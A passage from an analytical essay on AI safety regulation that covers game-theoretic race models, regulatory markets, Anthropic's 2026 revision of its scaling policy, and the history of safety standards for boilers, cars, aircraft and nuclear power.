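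Governments that reward regulators for catching unsafe developers can create a cycle. Regulators start enforcing, developers become safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The cycle ends if users refuse to adopt AI unless its regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing once more than an eighth of users adopt AI only on this condition, even if every developer already complies. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, regulators lose by enforcing unless the reward is large. Users may then avoid AI that would have benefited them.

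This remedy assumes that users can judge regulators, which may be no easier than judging the hidden quality of an AI product. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a later model in the same tradition, treats trust as checking less often. It suggests that if users trust AI systems completely, companies can shift increasing risk onto them, so some checking has to continue even when everything seems to be going well.

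### A market in regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic propose that private firms do much of the regulating. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and any that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose their licence.

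Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while standards bodies have the skill but no democratic mandate to decide, for example, what counts as unfair discrimination by a hiring program. In the regulatory market they propose, elected governments would set the goals and private firms would invent the methods for meeting them. Those methods might include software that automatically monitors a bank's AI, or red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

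How the government pays these regulators is crucial. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that can be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs a regulator 1 and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while lax regulators catch none. Developers can see which kind they face, and they behave safely only if the regulator is thorough.

Suppose being thorough costs a regulator 1 more than being lax, and the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer the regulator catches. A thorough regulator scares developers into being safe, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a lax regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore become lax and developers stay unsafe. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if an unsafe developer slips through. The thorough regulator then earns 0.2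 and the lax one earns 0. This works if the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. In their simulations, many regulators became thorough where a rule was needed, though some still drifted back to being lax.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government that regulates directly and is equally good at detection. Unlike the market, direct regulation deterred all unsafe development in the range where a rule helps. They still preferred the market under uncertainty, because a government would keep punishing risk-taking where the model considers it beneficial, whereas private regulators would stop. Like Han's thresholds, this advantage depends on leaving out harm to outsiders. In an illustration about language models, Bova and colleagues assume a risk of disaster around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed, and conclude that regulation would mostly be excessive, which few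 members of the public would accept. When they add harm to outsiders, excessive regulation matters much less and stricter enforcement becomes worthwhile.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of vigilant incentives. The government must find out for itself which unsafe developers the regulators missed, and this takes some of the expertise that it turned to private regulators for lack of. A government can count traffic accidents because they are frequent, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen so that it can count them. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, an expert group would judge whether a red-teaming company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is secure. A regulator would then keep its licence by persuading the experts, without anyone measuring the outcome itself.

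Similar proposals now use the term "independent verification organisations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a study of such bodies for Virginia and an October 2026 Reuters report on a dispute over how much of the AI industry's independent reviews should become public. Publication matters a great deal in Alalawi's model because users cannot reward a good regulator if they never see its findings.

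### What the models leave out

None of these researchers estimated their numbers from the AI industry. Han and colleagues used models because data on the race were scarce, so the results show how a rule could work but don't predict how large its effect would be. The evolutionary models are also a loose fit for frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead more than firms that learn by imitation.

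The models treat safety work only as a delay, although a safer product may also sell better. They assume that everyone knows which actions are safe, and most also assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI development need not follow this pattern. Laboratories might share safety tests, attack one another's AI systems to find faults, or agree in advance to share unusually large profits.

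Experiments have begun to test how people behave in such races. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just chosen it. This supports the assumption that one competitor's carelessness prompts another's. Unsafe choices were rarer when the private risk of disaster was highest, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. When language models played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), their strategies were more extreme than people's, so the models are a poor substitute for human players.

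### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, allows a rough real-world test of these race models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic made this commitment alone, and no law enforced it. The company removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

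Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards on its own, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments.

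Anthropic also cited competition in its explanation. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

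The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and to report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Critics answered that a promise is worth little if a company drops it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and some now dismissed safety commitments from any AI lab. The post also raises the question of why other companies should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

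The two-developer game predicts this outcome fairly well. A developer that promises to be safe while its rival promises nothing earns 1 instead of 2, so it has a reason to withdraw. But the game doesn't explain why the promise lasted almost two and a half years. Anthropic says it introduced one set of stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Safeguards were apparently cheap enough then that companies adopted some without facing a fine. The dilemma became harder as Anthropic looked ahead to more expensive ones.

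Anthropic's argument also depends on its being more careful than its rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that stops racing usually makes everyone safer. With maximum enmity, no information and μ at 2, going from five teams to four reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. But that model treats all teams alike. If an unusually careful team drops out, the risk could rise instead. Anthropic may well be right that it is more careful, but a company is a poor judge of its own carefulness, and any competitor could make the same argument.

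The pledges that Han and colleagues modelled were mutual and carried penalties, so this case is not evidence against them. Anthropic risked only its reputation, which was not enough to keep the promise in place. It could also rewrite the policy whenever it liked, and it issued three further versions between April and the end of May 2026. A technical standard backed by law would remove this freedom but not the ambiguity about thresholds. The race models can't be used to resolve that ambiguity because their players always know what counts as safe.

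In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this idea with two firms that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. In one form of restraint, the leading firm gets a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

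### Do standards slow the careful and let the careless win?

The Anthropic case raises a common objection to safety standards, which is that careful developers will follow a standard and lose time, while careless ones will ignore it and win. A standard could then make the world more dangerous even if every measure in it is sensible.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building a powerful system first, and a 2% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. A careless rival has the other 30% chance of being first, and a 20% risk of disaster if it wins. The standard halves the risk for any developer that follows it, but takes time to follow.

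| Case | Careful developer wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless one wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 70% | 2% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Only the careful developer follows it | 60% | 1% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Both must follow it | 70% | 1% | 10% | 3.7% |

If only the careful developer follows the standard, overall risk rises once that developer's chance of winning falls below about 66%. A drop of four percentage points is enough to cancel the standard's benefit. Most of the danger comes from the careless developer, so a small change in each developer's chance of winning affects overall risk more than further improvement by the careful one.

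The objection is therefore strong against a demanding voluntary standard in a close race, but much weaker against a standard that binds both developers. In the example, a binding standard lowers the risk most because it changes the careless developer's behaviour. It may burden the careful developer very little if it only requires what careful developers already do. A careful developer with a long lead can also accept some delay without losing the race, such as a three-month test when it is a year ahead.

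Much then depends on whether the rule binds the careless developer. Alalawi and colleagues note that companies may move to escape strict rules, but that governments can track computing hardware more easily than software. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see governments in China, Europe and the United States converging on policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. They also report that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. These findings partly counter the common worry that Chinese developers would ignore limits adopted elsewhere. But China's binding rules still deal mainly with content and security rather than catastrophe, and the companies' pledges are voluntary, as Anthropic's was.

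## How safety standards worked for boilers, cars and aircraft

Steam boilers, cars and airliners are all far safer today than in their early decades, and governments have since made safety standards binding for each. Boudry and Friederich cite cars and aircraft as evidence that competition and strict rules together can make a technology safer. Accidents became much rarer, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from standards, how much from competition, and how much would have happened anyway.

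### Steam boilers

A boiler holds very hot water under pressure. If its shell cracks, much of the water turns to steam almost instantly and the boiler explodes. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 explosions in the United States in 1880. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), by a pipe contractor, puts the total for the decade above 2,000. Factory owners often turned up the pressure as they liked, and inspections were haphazard. Federal law required inspections of steamboat boilers, but the Sultana's boilers still exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,000 people.

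Insurers acted before most governments did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered, since it had to pay when one exploded. But factory owners didn't have to buy insurance, and the explosions continued. In March 1905, a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, temporarily put an old boiler back into service. It exploded, flew through three floors and the roof, and brought the building down, killing 58 people.

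Massachusetts then wrote the first state boiler code, and Ohio and Michigan followed with their own. Manufacturers found it expensive to satisfy a different code in each state. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1914–15. ASME says volunteers wrote it, including people who made boilers and people who used them. The code became binding only as states adopted it into their own rules.

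California adopted the 1914 edition of the boiler code. Boiler owners there had to report their boilers' locations every year and, on 14 days' notice, prepare them for an internal inspection or a pressure test. The rules exempted farm boilers and small low-pressure ones. Western manufacturers had feared that eastern firms would take over the market. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the state's largest manufacturer instead built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before, at 30% lower cost. Demand may have been rising anyway, but a single design legal in many states would have cut costs. The boiler code was partly what Cihon calls a network standard, which helps to explain why manufacturers were willing to write it.

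Deaths are now rare. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which represents the officials who enforce the code, counted 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001, or about 13 a year. The code is only part of the reason, because steel also improved, welded seams replaced riveted ones, and electric motors allowed many factories to get rid of their boilers. Better evidence for binding rules comes from the period before them, when decades of competition between boilermakers and almost 40 years of inspections by insurers did not end disasters like the one in Brockton.

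### Car standards and the fall in road deaths

American carmakers offered factory-fitted lap belts from 1956, but few people used them. In 1966 Congress passed a law that led to mandatory Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the first of which took effect in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without the agency approving each model before sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls.

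In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks over 662 billion miles of driving. In 2012, 21,696 died over 2,653 billion miles, so the death rate per mile had fallen by 81%. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, separates the effect of safer vehicles from everything else, such as better roads, emergency medicine and changes in who drives. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

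| Year (1960 = 100) | Deaths per mile | Risk from the vehicle | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 44 | 87 | 51 |
| 2012 | 19 | 44 | 43 |

Most of the early improvement had little to do with vehicle standards. In the decade from 1965, many interstate highways opened, more women drove, and the large generation born after the Second World War began to outgrow its most dangerous driving years. New cars also took years to replace old ones. Comparing death rates before and after the 1966 law would therefore give the standards far too much credit. Vehicles contributed mainly after 1984, and their contribution jumped only once, when state laws led millions of people to wear seat belts that their cars had had for years.

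Kahane estimates lives saved by starting from actual deaths and calculating how many more people would have died without each device. His figures come from NHTSA studies that compared vehicles built just before and just after a device was introduced. For example, of 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology, an energy-absorbing steering column would have saved 121. Wearing modern belts would have saved 369 of the remaining 879, and adding air bags would have saved about 129 of the last 510. Such estimates add up to 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012.

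NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* raises the figure to more than 860,000 for 1968 to 2019 and credits it to the standards. That gives the standards too much credit, because the total includes devices that manufacturers installed before any rule required them. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute 63% of the benefits to the rules and 37% to voluntary installation. They assume that, without a rule, the share of new vehicles with a device would have stayed where it was just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30% of new cars had the device then and all have it now, they credit the rule with the other 70%. Popular devices would probably have kept spreading without a rule, so 63% may be too high. It could also be too low if manufacturers installed some devices early because they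 expected regulation.

The safety equipment was worth its cost, whoever deserves the credit for it. By 2019 it added about $2,400 to the price of an average car. Over 52 years it cost about $1 trillion in total and saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, property damage and similar losses. Including the value people place on life and health raises the benefits to $17.3 trillion.

Two comparisons make the effect of the 1966 law look smaller. American deaths per mile had been falling by about 3% a year since 1920, and the later 81% fall over 52 years is also about 3% a year. The law may have kept the decline going after easier improvements ran out, but it did not obviously speed it up. Between 1979 and 2002, according to Science Serving Society, total road deaths fell by 16% in the United States but by 46% to 51% in Britain, Canada and Australia. These totals aren't adjusted for how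 much more people drove, but vehicles probably didn't differ enough between these countries to explain the gap.

Competition also helped make cars safer once buyers could compare their safety. NHTSA has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979, and Kahane credits these ratings with life-saving improvements that no standard required. Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market, where buyers can't judge quality, would suggest publishing this kind of information. It worked for crash safety because the safer cars protected the people who bought them.

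### Whether drivers cancelled out the gains

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more fundamental objection to the standards. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices, but they assumed that people would drive as before. A driver who feels safer might drive faster. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman found evidence that drivers had taken more risks since the rules began. He estimated that this offset the devices' effect on deaths almost completely, with fewer deaths among car occupants but more among pedestrians, and that there were more non-fatal accidents.

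Later researchers mostly accepted that some drivers respond this way but disagreed about how much. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that the engineering gains were much larger than the response. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used better data and found little or no offset. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" but says his critics accept the basic theory.

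Seat-belt laws offer a cleaner test because American states introduced them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts save lives overall, but significantly fewer than NHTSA's estimate implied. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else had a smaller effect, which disappeared under some statistical methods. Most versions of the analysis showed no change in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, contrary to Peltzman's prediction, but a few showed an increase.

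The best evidence for Peltzman's view concerns devices that drivers chose to buy. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers responded to the added safety by driving faster. This doesn't rule out an effect on deaths, which air bags are mainly meant to prevent. Drivers' responses may also depend on whether they notice a device. They can feel better brakes every day, but few would drive faster because their steering column collapses in a crash. On balance, riskier driving seems to have offset part of the gain from safer cars, but not most of it.

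### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, shows how vehicle regulation works when AI does the driving. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

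These differences are large, but the mileage is still small for measuring deaths. At the 2012 rate for human drivers, only about two vehicle occupants would have died over that distance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California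 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

A product with a good average record can still have an unacceptable fault. A car that handles ordinary traffic better than people do, for example, may still be dangerous to road workers. Because Waymo needs a permit, the regulator could deal with this narrowly. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator changed the permit to exclude freeways, while the cars kept running on city streets. Waymo can return to freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order did not apply there.

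California acted before anyone was injured, which regulators of boilers and early cars rarely did. It could act early because the failures happened in public and were easy to recognise. Competition alone might have corrected them more slowly, since the people at risk were road workers rather than Waymo's paying passengers.

### Certifying aircraft by the probability of failure

Aviation has the most impressive record. Airline safety researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reports that the rate of all accidents, fatal or not, fell from one per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 to one per 810,000 in 2020–2024.

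Government agencies write the main rules for aircraft, and industry committees supply much of the technical detail. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Failures with worse consequences must be less likely, and one that could destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. For a design with about 100 potential catastrophic failures to stay within that rate, each may occur only once per billion hours.

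No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a system failure from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a system fails only if two units fail in the same hour, and each unit fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both units, such as water in a shared compartment, the system fails about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. The method works only if engineers have thought of the shared causes. Regulators don't apply it to software errors, which have no meaningful failure rate of this kind. They rely instead on standards for how developers write and check the code.

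After an accident, investigators look for what the calculation missed. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines airline accidents, publishes the causes and recommends changes, but the FAA sets the rules. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when the plane is too close to the ground.

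Regulation is not the only explanation for the improvement. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines, and airlines had their own reasons to buy radar and flight simulators. In 1978 the US Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes but left safety regulation unchanged, which offers a partial test of the effect of competition. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fatal accidents on major airlines' domestic flights averaged 6.3 a year from 1955 to 1977 and 3.8 a year from then until 1990, although airlines flew more. Lower fares may also have saved lives on the roads, since driving is over 100 times more hazardous per mile than flying, according to another Cato Institute article.

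Stronger competition between airlines did not undermine safety while the safety rules stayed in place, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. It does not show that competition made flying safer, because accidents were already declining before 1978.

### Whether passengers made flying safe

Boudry and Friederich make the stronger claim that airline customers have selected mainly for safety. They say airlines compete by publishing their safety records, investigating every accident and persuading passengers that they take safety seriously. They also credit regulation and better engineering, so their case doesn't depend entirely on passengers' choices.

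Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety* describes the industry differently. Airlines usually don't mention how their safety compares with a rival's, and similar airlines in the same region generally have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage finds this surprising at first, because in theory some airlines should charge more for exceptional safety and others should offer less safety at lower fares.

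In his model, a passenger picks the safer of two otherwise identical airlines if the harm a crash would do her, valued in money, exceeds

difference in fare / difference in the probability of a crash

A passenger who values avoiding a crash at more than $10 million would pay $10 more to fly with an airline whose crash risk is lower by one in a million. But passengers cannot observe so small a difference, so the safer airline cannot charge the extra $10, much as sellers of good used cars in Akerlof's market cannot charge more because buyers cannot tell which cars are good.

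Passengers could also punish an airline after a crash by avoiding it. Airlines can insure against most direct costs of a crash but not against losing customers, so the threat of lost demand ought to be their main financial incentive to prevent one. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand otherwise expected. They found little or no loss before the 1978 reform and only weak signs of one afterwards. Share prices fell little compared with the total cost of the crash to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall in an airline's stock value as $4.5 million, for an accident that may kill a hundred people.

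Aircraft manufacturers face a harsher market. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss. This makes sense because airlines are expert buyers who can learn what went wrong and order from another manufacturer. But Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that changes in share prices give airlines a direct reason to become safer.

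Passengers' demand for safety probably did matter, though mostly not through their choice of airline. A crash can make people afraid of flying in general, so every airline gains if its rivals are safe too. Frightened passengers can also demand stricter rules as voters. In both cases, the demand for safety works through a common standard. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that it shaped aviation, but they give too much weight to competition between airlines.

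### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a new version of an old design, and software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In each case the sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down as the pilots struggled to raise it.

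Competition had shaped the design. Boeing was trying to catch up with a fuel-efficient Airbus model, and the airlines, though expert buyers, rewarded low cost. They wanted a new 737 that their pilots could fly without expensive retraining, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

The FAA's standard should have revealed the problem, but Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure rather than a "catastrophic" one. That rating allowed about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and it allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, but its simulator tests had not included the many other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off in the cockpit.

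The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, since they know the design best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, much more power to move the tail, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and grounded it only after the second crash, two days after China did.

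The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, though much of that cost arose because regulators had banned the aircraft from flying. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, but delegation continued. Delegation can work if the regulator can check the assumptions that matter most, but in this case the FAA relied on the manufacturer for those as well.

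### What the successes had in common

Accidents in all these industries, such as factory explosions and airliner crashes, were hard to overlook. Car crashes were also common enough for NHTSA to estimate how well each safety device worked. Flights crash too rarely for such estimates, so aviation investigators study individual accidents closely. If regulators hear about failures that hurt nobody, they can learn from those too, as California did with Waymo.

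Engineers mostly knew how these machines failed. A boiler inspector could look for cracks, and an aircraft designer can list the ways each part might fail and trace the effects. Boudry and Friederich, who point out that regulators of nuclear reactors use the same techniques, accept that the risks of AI are harder to list in advance. Listing failures is also not enough to prevent accidents. Boeing had considered the failure that caused the 737 MAX crashes but had misjudged how pilots would respond to it.

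Officials needed the power to act on what they found and the willingness to use it, even when that would cost a large company money. Seat-belt laws saved more lives where police could stop drivers for breaking them, and California could change Waymo's permit within days of the latest incidents. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, when its own analysis predicted more crashes, but it did not.

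Each industry could learn from a failure and continue. States wrote boiler codes after factories exploded, and the FAA required new equipment after airliners crashed. This process made the technologies safer over decades, but it relied on people dying first and on each accident being small enough for society to survive and correct the cause. Regulators could not use it for an AI accident that left no chance to make corrections.

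## What strict standards cost in nuclear power and medicines

Boilers, cars and aircraft became much safer under strict rules, with drawbacks most people would accept. Nuclear power and medicines are the strongest historical case against such rules, because delaying a power station or a drug can leave people relying on something more dangerous. Some critics of regulation argue that these delays have killed more people than the rules have saved.

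### Deaths from different sources of electricity

Nuclear power kills far fewer people than the fuels it usually competes with. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, found the greatest harm to health from lignite, coal and oil, much less from gas, and less still from nuclear power. The French association Sauvons le Climat (2023) lists these estimates per terawatt-hour, or billion kilowatt-hours:

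| Source | Deaths | Cases of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Lignite | 32.6 | 298 |
| Coal | 24.5 | 225 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 161 |
| Biomass | 4.6 | 43 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 30 |
| Nuclear | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. On these figures, generating the same electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year, mostly through air pollution, while the reactor would kill fewer than one.

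A newer comparison by Our World in Data, which Writing Partners republished, puts nuclear power at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Its figures for coal, oil and gas come from the 2007 paper, so it is not independent evidence about those fuels. The nuclear figure depends on how many cancers Chernobyl will eventually cause, which nobody knows. But even 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl, 15 times the World Health Organization's projection for the people most exposed, would leave nuclear power safer than gas. They would add only about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours.

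However, these figures cover reactors that operate mostly under strict rules. They show that replacing nuclear power with coal is deadly, but not how many people reactors would kill under weaker rules.

### Dose limits and "as low as reasonably achievable"

Regulators limit the dose of radiation that people may routinely receive. The US limits are 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public, who already receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. It has applied in the United States for 50 years, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026).

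ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. A common estimate is that each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. To detect the effect of one rem, a study would have to distinguish 20% from 20.05%, which is almost impossible when smoking and diet also affect the rate. The NRC adopted the model in 1991 as a matter of policy, because it had no convincing evidence of a safe dose.

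It is hard to decide when to stop reducing exposure. Suppose a regulator values sparing one person one rem at $5,000. With the risk estimate above, that is $10 million for each death avoided. A plant that spends $20,000 per rem is spending $40 million per death avoided, money that could probably save more lives elsewhere. The NRC reports that operators' spending varies widely and that their benchmarks are generally far higher than its own.

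### What made reactors expensive

Safety rules could have led to more deaths from coal only if they made reactors slower or more expensive to build. American reactors did become more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four standard reactor designs they studied, the first plant built was the cheapest, although engineers had expected later plants to become cheaper with practice.

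*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and they fell in some countries and periods. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive, which suggests that American conditions, possibly including regulation, caused the rise in American costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* emphasises the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and delays and costs then rose sharply.

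Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, dispute this account. They say that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also point out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

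Their other main objection is that Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. At 8% interest, a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion costs about $6.1 billion if the builder spends the money evenly over five years, but $7.5 billion over ten. Overnight costs therefore understate the cost of delays, including those caused by regulators.

Eash-Gates and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of regulation. From 1976 to 1987, 72% of the increase in costs came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. A government database from the time listed the rapid growth of safety rules among the causes. Designers kept changing their plans to meet new requirements, so builders had to redo work. But in interviews, workers also described ordinary bad management. Workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours,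 and in one survey missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time.

For the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, the researchers attribute about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. This probably understates regulation's full effect on the building's cost, because it leaves out redesigns made partly for safety. It is also a poor guide to the rest of the plant, since the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the total. Regulation made American reactors more expensive, but weaker rules alone would not have made them cheap. Some of the added cost came from changing the rules during construction, which regulators can avoid without lowering safety.

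### The American reforms

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations, partly to help quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. Executive Order 14300 required the agency to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the standard that exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

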